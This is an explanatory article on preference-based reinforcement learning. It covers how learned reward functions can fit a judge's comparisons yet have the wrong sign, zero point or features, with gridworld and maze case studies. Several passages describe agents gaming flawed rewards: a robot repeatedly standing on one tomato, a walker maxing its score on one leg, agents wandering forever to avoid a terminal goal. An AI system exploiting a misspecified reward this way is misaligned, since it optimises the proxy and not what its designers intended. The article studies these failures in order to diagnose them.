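# Reward functions learned from preferences that fit the data but have the wrong structure

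## What is a reward learned from preferences, and what does it mean for it to be right?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect a high total of numerical rewards. The reward function is the rule that assigns these rewards. A programmer can write this rule in a line or two for a board game, but it is hard to know what to write for a robot that should fold laundry neatly.

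Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons to learn a reward function. A judge looks at two short stretches of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. After several hundred picks, a program fits a reward function to them, and the agent trains on that function. The fitted function can predict the judge's picks very well and still differ from the one the designer had in mind. For example, it may be positive where the intended reward is negative, or respond to the wrong features of the scene.

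### A walk across a grid

A simple example is a gridworld, a toy environment made of cells, with five rows and five columns. The agent starts in the top-left cell, and the goal is in the bottom-right. Each cell is a state, and the actions are up, down, left and right. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal quickly, so the reward after each move is minus the agent's remaining distance to the goal, counted in moves. The start is eight moves from the goal, so a first step to the right earns −7. A step into the goal earns 0.

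The return of a stretch of behaviour is the sum of its rewards. The shortest walk from corner to corner has a return of −7 − 6 − 5 − 4 − 3 − 2 − 1 − 0 = −28, and every detour lowers it. Many tasks also use a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, which gives earlier rewards more weight and keeps the return finite when behaviour could go on for ever. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, the same walk has a return of about −23.

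The goal cell is a terminal state, so the episode ends there and no reward follows. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines a terminal state as one where every action leads back to the same state with certainty and gives zero reward. The definition matters in this grid because every other cell gives a negative reward, so reaching the goal stops the losses.

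A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. An example is "go right until the wall, then down". Nothing in this grid happens by chance, but in another grid an icy floor might send the agent sideways one time in ten. Policies are then judged by their expected return, which is the average return over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. A Markov decision process, the standard formal description of such a task, consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a starting point, a discount factor and a reward function.

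### From comparisons to numbers

When learning from preferences, the learner cannot see the designer's reward and relies on a judge instead. The judge sees two segments, each a short run of states and actions without rewards, and marks one as better. Judges can usually also declare a tie, which counts as half a vote for each segment, or refuse to compare the pair, which removes it from the data. The learner keeps its own estimate of the reward, which can be a table with one number per cell in a small grid and is a neural network in larger problems.

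To predict the judge's choice between segments A and B, the model adds up its guessed rewards over each and puts the two sums into a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(return of A) / (e^(return of A) + e^(return of B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(return of A − return of B))

Chess players know the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' points gives an estimate of who will win.

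Suppose, for example, that the learner's guess already matches the designer's reward. Segment A begins one move in from the start corner, takes three steps towards the goal and then one step back, so it enters cells at distances 6, 5, 4 and 5 from the goal. Its return is −20. Segment B begins in the start corner and takes four steps towards the goal, entering cells at distances 7, 6, 5 and 4, for a return of −22. A's return is higher by 2, so the predicted probability that the judge chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so returns of 22 and 20 would give the same probability.

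(Plenty of people would choose B, which contains no wasted move. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, built a rival model of judgement around cases of this kind, in which segments compete on how little they depart from optimal behaviour.)

The model then learns by reducing the error in its predictions, usually measured by the cross-entropy loss. For a single pair, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. If the judge picks A, the loss is −ln 0.88, about 0.13. If the judge picks B, it is −ln 0.12, about 2.13. Training raises the rewards in the chosen segment and lowers those in the other, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, so the rewards change about seven times as much if the judge picks B as they do if the judge picks A. For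 a cell that both segments enter equally often, the increases and decreases cancel and the reward stays the same, at least when the learned reward function is a plain table.

Each answer from the judge covers several steps and doesn't show which of them led the judge to give it. Verma and Metcalf (2024) stress in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* that many reward functions give the preferred segment the higher return but distribute the reward wrongly within it, and that without enough comparisons the choice among these functions is arbitrary.

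### Where the method came from, and why the judge is often a program

Researchers had learned from rankings and ratings before 2017, mostly in small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the approach with neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. The agent acted and trained on the current reward estimate while people compared clips of one to two seconds and the reward network was refitted to all the comparisons so far. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. The team also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. This result mattered more because no benchmark supplied a reward for backflips. Researchers later used the same formula for language models, where the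 judge compares two answers to a prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the canonical way to build a reward model.

Much of the later work on simulated control starts from PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), an algorithm designed to learn more from each answer. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and the loss but changes how the agent is trained. A beginner agent moves at random, and a judge can say little of use about two clips of random movement, so PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without a task, rewarding it for reaching states unlike those it has already seen. It then trains the policy with an off-policy method, which reuses old experience instead of discarding it. The rewards stored with that experience come from an outdated estimate, so PEBBLE relabels all of it each time the estimate changes. On simulated locomotion tasks, its agents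 performed as well as agents trained directly on the true reward after 1,400 answers.

Those 1,400 answers came from a script. The designer writes a reward function, called the oracle reward, and hides it from the learner. For each pair of segments, the script reports which one has the higher return under the oracle reward. A script is faster and cheaper than a person, who takes a few seconds per comparison, and a fair test needs many runs of several algorithms. Researchers who know the oracle reward can also score the finished agent exactly. They can compare the learned reward with the oracle reward number by number, which they can't do with a human judge because there is no second function to examine.

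*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, called evaluation on perfect scripted judges alone unrealistic and added judges with one flaw each. One picks at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, another gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time, and another puts more weight on the end of the clip. PEBBLE and a version of the 2017 method did fairly well when the labels were correct but often did poorly when they could be wrong.

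The basic set-up has hardly changed in five years. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) uses the same formula, the same loss and a scripted judge, then corrupts between 10 and 40 per cent of the judge's answers in ways that depend on what the clips contain. For example, errors can be more likely when two clips look alike. An algorithm designed to filter out bad labels lost much of its performance under some of these corruptions, and methods with no filter beat it in most settings. Results from perfect judges therefore probably overstate how well the methods work. They are still the clearest evidence of what a learner recovers when all the answers are correct, and any flaw that appears even then cannot be caused by the judge's errors.

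An oracle reward is also correct only because researchers define it as correct. Lee, Smith and Abbeel found that a simulated walker trained on a standard hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. With two hundred human comparisons, they got it to use both legs.

### Three tests of a learned reward

Papers often say that a method "recovers" the reward or learns a "good" one. That can mean any of three things, and one can be true without the others.

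The first is preference fit, which is how well the learned reward predicts which of two segments the judge prefers. The simplest way to test it is to hold some comparisons out of training and count how many the reward predicts correctly. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses a rank correlation that runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If there are no ties, predicting nine out of ten comparisons correctly gives a score of 0.8.

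The structure of a reward function includes the sign of its values, their zero point, their order and relative sizes across states, and the features they depend on. Testing whether a learned reward has the right structure requires an oracle reward to compare it with. In *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2022) made this comparison in an eight-by-eight gridworld. The reward learned with PEBBLE correctly decreased with distance from the goal, but it was positive in every state when it should not have been.

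Policy success is how well a policy trained on the learned reward does the task, measured by the oracle reward or by success rate. Most papers report this test, but a good reward can fail it if the training algorithm does a poor job.

A learned reward can produce a successful policy and fit the preference data perfectly, yet still have the wrong structure. Suppose Maria likes the Thai place best, the pizzeria second and the canteen least, but a program that orders her lunch has learned to rank them Thai, canteen, pizzeria. Its policy succeeds because it orders Thai food every day. If every comparison she answered included the Thai place, the learned reward also fits her answers perfectly. Nobody notices that the bottom two are swapped until the Thai place closes and the program orders from the canteen instead of the pizzeria. The example adapts one from *Quantifying Differences in Reward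 Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), which uses three states A, B and C and an agent that goes to A as long as it can reach it.

Good fit does not guarantee success either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a reward model for a language model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train the model extremely slowly. This happens when it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the model is likely to produce, because the gradient used for training is then almost zero. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. In experiments, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it.

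The right test depends on what the reward is for. To get this agent across this grid, someone needs only a reward whose optimal policy crosses it, and the individual numbers don't matter. Verma and Metcalf (2024) use roughly this standard, calling a reward function "well-aligned" if the policy learned from it is optimal under the target reward. Training a second agent on the same reward, or using the reward in a building with different corridors, requires a stricter test, and reading the numbers as a record of what the judge values requires an even stricter one.

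McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) write in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that someone who only needs a policy that works passably in the training environment can keep the policy and discard the reward, but then the method has not really learned a reward function. That seems right as a point about what "reward" means, though an engineer who only wanted the policy still has what they needed.

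According to Skalse and colleagues, data are generally good enough for a given use if every reward function compatible with them leads to the same result in that use. By that standard, Maria's comparisons were good enough for ordering lunch in July.

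## What do gridworld comparisons of learned and oracle rewards show?

A learned reward is easiest to compare with the oracle reward in a world small enough that both fit on a page, so Verma and Metcalf chose a gridworld in 2022. Their grid is an eight-by-eight version of the five-by-five one above, with the same start and goal corners. The oracle reward is again based on minus the number of moves left to the goal (the Manhattan distance), and the start corner is 14 moves away.

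The judge is an error-free script that compares two eight-step segments and picks the one with the lower mean distance to the goal. By default, each method gets 40 of these answers. The agent then trains by tabular Q-learning, which stores a value for each cell and action and moves it towards the return that follows. This algorithm is reliable in a grid of 64 cells, so if the agent never reaches the goal, the reward is the most likely cause.

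Verma and Metcalf say that a learned reward has recovered the oracle's structure if it is negative in every cell and decreases with distance from the goal. They also check whether the reward produces a policy that reaches the goal.

### The right order with the wrong sign

They compared PEBBLE with their own method, PRIOR, which adds soft constraints on how the reward is spread over the steps of a segment. PEBBLE's all-positive reward, mentioned earlier, was the result of 40 answers. With the same number, PRIOR's reward also fell with distance from the goal, but it was negative everywhere. PRIOR needed 40 answers to recover the reward and a policy that reached the goal, and PEBBLE needed 96. (Verma and Metcalf give PEBBLE's figure once as 96 and once as over 96.)

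The sign of the reward matters here because the episode ends at the goal. Suppose every step gives a reward of 0.1. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in this experiment, an agent that wanders forever gets a return of 10, while one that walks straight to the goal gets about 1.3. A slightly higher reward near the goal doesn't help, because the agent can wander there instead. The judge's answers don't rule out such a reward, because the two segments in each comparison are equally long, so adding the same number to every cell raises both returns equally.

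Verma and Metcalf did not test why PEBBLE's rewards came out positive. A plausible reason is the reward network's starting level. *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that an untrained network's rewards varied widely across the cells of a seven-by-seven grid when its random starting weights were drawn using Xavier initialisation, a standard method. Training on comparisons raises some rewards and lowers others, so it may do little to correct their overall level. The paper's remedy is to pretrain the network until almost every cell starts at a chosen value, such as 0.4. This makes the starting level known, though 0.4 would have the wrong sign in Verma and Metcalf's grid. Setting all the weights to zero also gives every cell the same starting reward, but the agents then did poorly.

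Verma and Metcalf also varied segment length. With segments of three or five steps, neither method recovered the reward or a policy that reached the goal. With eight or twelve steps, PRIOR's rewards were negative everywhere and fell with distance, but some of PEBBLE's were still not negative.

If the number of answers stayed at the default of 40, the experiment can't separate the effect of longer segments from the effect of seeing more of the grid, so it doesn't show that a judge needs to see longer stretches of behaviour. Forty pairs of three-step segments contain 240 steps in total, and forty pairs of twelve-step segments contain 960. PEBBLE failed with 960 steps and succeeded with 96 pairs of eight-step segments, which contain 1,536.

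### The right policy with the wrong shape

Verma and Metcalf suspected that PEBBLE's main difficulty was the sign, so they ran a test in which the sign could not go wrong. They passed the network's output x through the formula

r = (tanh(x) − 1) / 2

Tanh returns a number between −1 and 1, so r lies between −1 and 0. The goal has a reward of 0. With this constraint, both methods produced the optimal policy.

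The PRIOR and PEBBLE agents crossed the grid equally well, but PRIOR's learned reward was closer to the oracle reward. Verma and Metcalf compared each learned reward with the oracle using a correlation-based distance that is lower for more similar rewards and ignores whether they are positive or negative. PRIOR scored 0.54, which they call moderate recovery, and PEBBLE scored 0.82, which they call comparatively poor. Watching the agents would not have revealed this difference.

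We can infer very little from the policy about what either method learned in this test. Suppose a network has seen no comparisons and outputs 0 for every cell. The formula turns each 0 into −0.5, so every extra step lowers the agent's total reward by 0.5, and the shortest path to the goal is optimal. The constraint is therefore enough to produce the optimal policy without any answers from the judge. PEBBLE probably did learn something from its 40 answers, but the optimal policy isn't evidence of it.

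Without the constraint, PEBBLE ranked the cells correctly but gave their rewards the wrong sign. Adding the constraint corrected the sign, which fixed the policy, but the pattern of rewards still matched the oracle's poorly.

The constrained version's distance score of 0.82 is worse than one might expect if PEBBLE's unconstrained reward fell with distance as it should. The formula may have changed what the network learned, or the score may reflect errors in the relative sizes of rewards that are hard to see in a picture of the grid. Verma and Metcalf report distance scores only for rewards that are negative everywhere, so we can't check these explanations against a score for the unconstrained reward.

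The study is also small. It has one target reward, and Verma and Metcalf call it a preliminary investigation. They say the results carried over to larger grids but give no figures for those grids, and the text doesn't include error bars or the number of repeated runs. The gap between 0.54 and 0.82, or between 40 answers and 96, could therefore shrink or grow with another random seed. This matters less for the positive rewards, because one clear case is enough to show that a perfect judge and a standard method can produce a reward with the wrong sign, though it can't show how often this happens.

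### Reward in the wrong place

PEBBLE's reward in the grid at least depended on the right feature, distance from the goal. In other small environments, learned rewards have depended on the wrong region or event.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) uses a maze called FoodLava, a square of 10 by 10 units in which the agent moves freely instead of from cell to cell. The oracle reward is 1 for each step in the "food" region in the top-right corner, −1 for each step in a strip of "lava" on the left, and 0 elsewhere. Every episode lasts exactly 200 steps, so the agent can't gain or lose reward by ending it early, and the problem of the positive rewards doesn't arise.

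The learned reward is a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent's vertical position is at least 8. In this maze, the questions divide the map into rectangles, each with a single reward, so a reader can lay the rectangles over the maze and see where they don't fit. A script compared whole episodes recorded from an agent trained on the oracle reward. After 600 comparisons, the tree had divided the maze into nine rectangles. They followed the layout fairly well, with negative rewards in the lava and positive rewards around the food, but one rectangle with a high reward was too tall.

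Bewley and Lecue then trained five agents on this reward. The agents sometimes stopped just below the food because the learned reward function gave them a positive reward for standing there, although the oracle gave none. Their scores under the oracle reward were only slightly below those of the agent trained on it directly, so a reader who saw only the scores would probably have attributed the gap to the training.

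The error was larger when people judged the episodes. Sixty-two participants gave 620 answers about the same recorded episodes, and the resulting reward was high across the upper third of the maze. Agents trained on it found their way through most of the maze but had no incentive to continue to the food. Bewley and Lecue suggest that the recordings were partly responsible. Most of the recorded episodes that reached the upper third went on to the food, so a preference for those episodes could just as easily be a preference for the upper third. Their method also spreads the credit for an episode evenly over its steps, which makes it harder to tell that the last part was the important one.

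If that explanation is right, the learned boundary should become more accurate when the judge sees episodes from the agent training on the learned reward. An agent that stops just short of the food produces the episodes needed to correct the mistake. In one such run, chosen at random from five with a scripted judge, the high-reward rectangle began at 7.95 horizontally and 8.06 vertically. The food begins at 8 in both directions.

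The timing of the judge's answers also mattered. Bewley and Lecue stopped updating the reward after 100 episodes in a run where one of them was the human judge. The high-reward region again extended beyond the food, and the agent's true performance declined as it kept training. When they spread the same number of answers over 300 episodes, the region no longer extended past the food. This compares only one run of each schedule, but the result fits the explanation.

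### Paid for standing on tomatoes

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports a similar confusion about events in a gridworld where a robot has 100 steps to water tomatoes. The robot waters a tomato by moving into its cell. It earns oracle reward only for its first visit to each of the nine tomato cells, so the best policy visits all of them.

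One method was a version of the 2017 approach, which learns the whole reward from comparisons. The scripted judge chose between complete episodes with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picked the worse one. In each round, the method received 361 new answers and refitted its reward to all the answers collected so far.

After 1,800 answers, about five rounds, the learned reward function rewarded the robot every time it entered a tomato cell, even if it had already watered that tomato, so the robot stayed on a single tomato. Over an episode, it could collect the learned reward nearly a hundred times for a spot that earned the oracle reward once, while the other tomatoes went dry.

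This reward is a reasonable interpretation of the data, because in many of the comparisons the judge preferred the episode with more visits to tomato cells. As long as the robot keeps moving, an episode with more steps on tomatoes will usually also have more watered tomatoes. A robot that stands still on a tomato adds steps without watering more tomatoes, but it has little reason to do that until it has learned the faulty reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the mistake as confusing a means (being in a tomato cell) with the end (visiting all of them).

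They also found that more answers did not steadily improve the method's performance, which fell after some rounds and rose again after later ones. The new episodes may partly explain this. Once the robot has spent an episode on one tomato, the judge can compare that episode with a better one, and the next reward can correct the mistake but may introduce another. A designer who could not see the oracle reward would have had trouble knowing when to stop.

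Another method in the same grid went wrong because its comparisons came from too small an area. It started with a hand-written reward function that also gave the robot reward for visiting a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered even if they aren't. The robot passed three tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler. The judge preferred episodes in which it visited more of those three, so the method raised the reward in that part of the grid. The robot kept going there and never explored the tomatoes in the top half, so the judge's answers gave almost no information about cells off its route.

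Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the main comparison of methods with three random seeds and later added six more, so their performance curves are better supported than anything in Verma and Metcalf's study. However, they describe what the learned function rewarded only qualitatively, with no table of learned and oracle values. Readers can therefore see what kind of mistake the method made after 1,800 answers, but not how large it was. Their proposed repair method, which uses preferences to correct a hand-written reward, did not make this mistake in their experiments.

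### When the two rewards agree

Learned rewards can also be very close to the original. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares learned and original rewards in two simulated worlds. These worlds are not grids, but they have a limited number of states and actions, so the researchers could plot the learned reward against the original for every state and action.

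The first world, Firefighters, has 1,200 states and seven actions. One oracle reward measures how professionally a firefighter acts, and another measures "proximity", which here means doing everything possible to save lives. The second world, Roadworld, is a network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai. It has separate rewards for low fuel use, comfort and short travel time.

In Roadworld, the learned rewards were almost identical to the originals. The researchers also combined the separate rewards with various weights, and the learned and original versions ranked all 1,000 random pairs of routes the same way. In Firefighters, where the original rewards follow more complicated rules, the individual learned values were less accurate, but the two versions still ranked over 98 per cent of pairs the same way.

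This looks much better than PEBBLE's result in the eight-by-eight grid, mainly because this judge reports the Bradley-Terry probability instead of only picking the better segment. In the earlier example of two walks with returns of −20 and −22, an ordinary judge would answer "A", while this one would answer "0.88", from which the learner can work out that A's return is higher by 2.

The researchers also used many more comparisons. For each reward, they used 10,000 pairs of trajectories in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld, with up to 50 steps in each trajectory. Verma and Metcalf used 40 pairs of eight-step trajectories. Their grid is much smaller, but Firefighters still had several times as many comparisons relative to the number of states and actions.

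Finally, the researchers limited the possible rewards in advance. The Firefighters network could only output values between −1 and 1, the range of the original rewards. In Roadworld, the network's inputs were the negatives of each road segment's fuel use, discomfort and travel time, which are exactly the three original rewards. The network could only output a weighted average of these inputs, with no constant added, so it could not learn a reward with the wrong sign. To learn the reward for fuel use, it had to put all the weight on the first input.

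The agreement between learned and oracle rewards shows that the Bradley-Terry formula can recover a reward's values quite accurately when the answers are detailed and plentiful and the model already has a suitable range. It is much weaker evidence that the formula can do so for a learner that gets a few dozen yes-or-no answers and has to find the level of the reward by itself.

Even in Roadworld, the agreement did not extend to the weights a simulated driver gave to the three concerns. In a second stage, the researchers used the learned rewards to estimate these weights from the driver's behaviour, without any comparisons. One driver gave no weight to fuel use, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to travel time. The method estimated weights of about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

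The policy based on these estimates nevertheless chose the same routes as the driver, apart from ties between equally good ones. Fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together in this network, so a driver who wants to save time chooses much the same routes as one who also wants to save fuel. The difference was slightly more visible among routes the driver would not have chosen, where the estimated and original weights gave the same ranking for 95 per cent of pairs. In a city where the fastest roads used the most fuel, the two sets of weights could lead to different routes.

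## Why do preferences leave the zero point of the reward open?

Subtracting 100 from every cell of the all-positive reward that PEBBLE learned in the eight-by-eight grid makes the reward negative everywhere, so the agent now has a reason to reach the goal. The new function predicts each of the judge's answers with exactly the same probability as the old one, so no number of comparisons gives grounds for choosing between them.

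### The constant cancels

Suppose a learner adds the same number c to the reward of every step before termination. If segments A and B both have n steps, both returns rise by nc:

(return of A + nc) − (return of B + nc) = return of A − return of B

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, so the predicted probability and the loss stay the same. For example, adding 10 to the reward at every step of the earlier four-step walks changes their returns from −20 and −22 to 20 and 18, but A's probability stays at 0.88. If the formula discounts rewards within a segment, each return increases by c(1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1)), which is also the same for both.

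Knox and colleagues use this derivation to show that the summed-reward model is not identifiable in tasks whose episodes can vary in length, meaning that even unlimited comparisons may not be enough to find a reward with the right optimal policies. Even a judge who reports exact probabilities, like the one in Firefighters and Roadworld, would report the same probabilities under both rewards.

The level of the reward must therefore come from something other than the preferences, possibly the network's random starting weights. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning, came close to isolating this effect. In one pair of tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two states until a ten-step limit, or leave for a third state, which ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version, so the agent should stay, and −1 in the other,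 so it should leave. An implementation of the 2017 preference method, run with 15 random seeds, matched an expert in some runs and did no better than random in others.

Freire and colleagues explain that the implementation compared segments of equal length, which all have the same return in these tasks, so the comparisons contained no information. The network therefore kept its random initial reward throughout training, and in such a simple world a random reward is sometimes good enough. This supports the earlier guess that PEBBLE's positive rewards were left over from its starting weights, but doesn't settle it, because PEBBLE's comparisons did contain information about which cells were better than others.

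### Three steps from the goal

A short corridor is enough to see what the constant does to behaviour. The agent is three steps from the goal, each step costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. It can walk to the goal or wander for ever:

Reaching the goal: −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71

Never arriving: −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10

When each step earns −1, walking to the goal is better than never arriving. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, each one earns +1. Reaching the goal is then worth 2.71 and never arriving is worth 10, so the best policy is to stay away from the goal.

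The shift has this effect because it stops when the episode does. If the agent went on receiving the extra 2 after reaching the goal, every behaviour would gain 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 and the ranking would stay the same. But a terminal state gives no reward, so an agent that finishes gives up the extra 2 on every later step. Measured at the moment it enters the goal, the loss is

0.9c + 0.81c + 0.729c + … = 0.9c / (1 − 0.9) = 9c

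With c = 2, that is 18. Adding 2 to every step therefore has the same effect on the agent's choices as leaving the rewards alone and charging it 18 for finishing:

| Reward | Reach the goal | Never arrive | Advantage of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | −2.71 | −10 | 7.29 |
| +1 per step | 2.71 | 10 | −7.29 |
| −1 per step, and −18 for finishing | −17.29 | −10 | −7.29 |

Engineers sometimes add such a constant on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching robots to move, includes a fixed positive "survival reward" at each time step to discourage behavior that ends episodes early. This makes sense when an episode ends early because the robot has fallen over. But a preference learner can learn the same survival reward by accident in a task where the episode ends because the robot has succeeded.

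A large bonus at the goal protects against this less than one would expect. In Knox and colleagues' delivery grid, a van gets a reward of 50 for reaching its destination and −1 for each step on an ordinary road. They compute its policies with a discount factor of 0.999. Suppose the learned reward is too high by 1.06 per step. From the cell next to the destination, the van then gets 51.06 for finishing, but a discounted total of 60 for driving around forever at 0.06 per step.

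A shift in the other direction makes the agent hurry, which can also be harmful. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) gives an example from a gridworld about side effects, where a movable box stands between the agent and its goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, while a longer route leaves it retrievable. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for the irreversible push and 0 otherwise, so the safe route scores +1 and the harmful one scores 0.

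Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step lowers the safe route's score to −6 and the harmful route's to −5, because the safe route takes seven steps and the harmful one takes five. The agent now prefers to ruin the box. Subtracting more than half a point per step is enough to reverse the choice. Both routes reach the goal, so someone who only checked whether the agent arrived would not notice the change.

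### When the constant does no harm

The shift is harmless if everything the agent could do from a given state takes the same number of steps. In the FoodLava maze, it adds 200c to the undiscounted return of every 200-step episode. In a task that never ends, it adds c / (1 − γ) to every return. The distinction still matters to people who design training algorithms. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) proves that its policy update is unaffected by constant shifts when there are no true terminal states, and adds that when there are terminal states, this invariance is "neither expected nor desired".

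Language-model training usually escapes the problem for another reason. Responses do vary in length, but the reward model typically scores each complete response once, so a response of twenty words and one of two thousand both gain c. If the model gives response y the probability π(y), its expected score after the shift is

Σ π(y) (r(y) + c) = Σ π(y) r(y) + c

because the probabilities add up to 1. The same policy is best before and after.

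Many training algorithms also remove the constant explicitly. A popular one, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If three responses score 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 3 and the differences are −2, −1 and 3. Adding 10 to each score raises the mean to 13 and leaves the differences unchanged. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) normalises scores the same way across a training batch. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) applies the group version to robots and gives each complete attempt at a task a single score, so the constant is added only once per attempt, even though attempts can also differ in length.

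Language-model preferences leave open a separate constant for each prompt, not just a single constant overall. Judges compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of that prompt's rewards changes no prediction. Subtracting a group mean removes these constants as well, but they cause trouble when engineers combine several reward models, for example by taking the lowest of their scores to guard against one model's mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the minimum and the median are meaningless if the constants differ between models. It proposes a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls their average towards zero.

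None of this would protect a language-model agent that received a learned reward after every action and could decide when to stop, because its total reward would include the constant once for every action, as in the corridor.

### Removing the ending

The most common fix is to make all episodes equally long, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Some of their simulated robotics tasks normally ended when the robot fell over. They let those episodes continue and instead added a penalty to the hidden reward, which the agent had to learn from comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the ends of episodes from the agent.

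Their stated reason was that endings give away information about the task, and they wanted human feedback to be the agent's only guidance. The documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning, gives the examples of MountainCar, where the episode ends when the car reaches the top of a hill, and CartPole, where it ends when a pole falls. A learner can solve either task by getting only the sign of the reward right, so a method that happens to be biased towards the correct sign will look better than it is. The library therefore raises an error by default if someone tries to train a preference learner on episodes of varying length.

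PEBBLE's reward would have worked in the eight-by-eight grid if episodes had a fixed length. Suppose every episode lasts 50 steps and the agent can stay in the goal corner, collecting that cell's reward at every step. An agent on a shortest path is always at least as close to the goal as it would be at the same step on any other path. So any reward that rises towards the goal makes a shortest path optimal, whether its values are positive or negative.

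The level of the reward is still arbitrary, though, so the problem returns if someone uses the same reward for a robot whose job does end. A fixed length also changes the task, because what the agent does after reaching the goal now affects its return, and the judge has to evaluate that behavior too. Training can also be slower, since early endings usually speed up learning by cutting out stretches where the outcome is already decided, according to the imitation documentation.

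Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed lengths are popular partly because the summed-reward model performs so poorly without them. They ask researchers who impose a fixed length to explain how it biases the set of optimal policies.

### Picking a level without evidence

Another repair is to set the zero point by a rule. Christiano and colleagues (2017) rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero because the comparisons left their position "underdetermined". This is still common in language-model training, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for stability because a reward model's raw scores can have an arbitrary offset. The method is safe in both settings, since the 2017 experiments had no variable-length episodes and a language model usually gets one score per response.

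A mean of zero can be badly wrong in a task that ends. Every step in the corridor has a reward of −1, so subtracting the mean leaves a reward of 0 everywhere, and the agent has no reason to walk to the goal. The result is worse in the five-by-five grid. The rewards along the shortest walk run from −7 to 0, with a mean of −3.5, so centring adds 3.5 to each. Stepping into the goal then earns 3.5, once. But an agent in the cell next to the goal can earn 2.5 per step for ever by pushing against the outer wall and staying where it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 25, so the agent would never enter the goal.

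The mean also depends on which experience is averaged. An agent that is still far from the goal most of the time has a lower average reward than one that has learned to reach it, so the zero point can move during training. Frye and Feige say that engineers can tune the mean by experiment, but would have to repeat this for every task, and some of the settings tried could produce unsafe behaviour. Frye and Feige's own method needs no zero point because it trains the policy directly on preferences, without a reward function.

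A third option is to limit the network's output. PEBBLE's tanh output limits the size of the shift but allows either sign. Verma and Metcalf used a stricter formula that allowed only negative rewards, which worked because they knew the agent should finish quickly.

In imitation learning, an agent can do better by looping than by copying the expert if the designer guesses the sign of the reward wrongly. In GAIL, a network learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that look like the expert's. Depending on the formula for the reward, it is always positive or always negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) works through a three-state example with positive rewards and a discount factor of 0.99. The expert takes two steps to the goal, but the agent could go back once and repeat the first step before finishing.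 This detour scores lower only if the reward for the first step is less than about 2 per cent of the reward for the last. With a fully trained network it is about 63 per cent, so the agent earns more by taking the detour.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested always-positive and always-negative rewards in several small environments. With positive rewards, agents failed to learn the task in any of them, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end the episode. In GoToDoor, where episodes could end in other ways, negative rewards produced shorter episodes but a lower success rate than rewards that could take either sign. An always-negative reward encourages the agent to end the episode whether or not it has completed the task.

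### Padding with zeros

Fixed lengths, centring and output limits do not change the judge's answers. Knox and colleagues change the data so that the zero point can be inferred from the answers. They treat a finished episode as continuing in a state where nothing happens, fix the reward there at zero, and include segments that reach this state before their last step.

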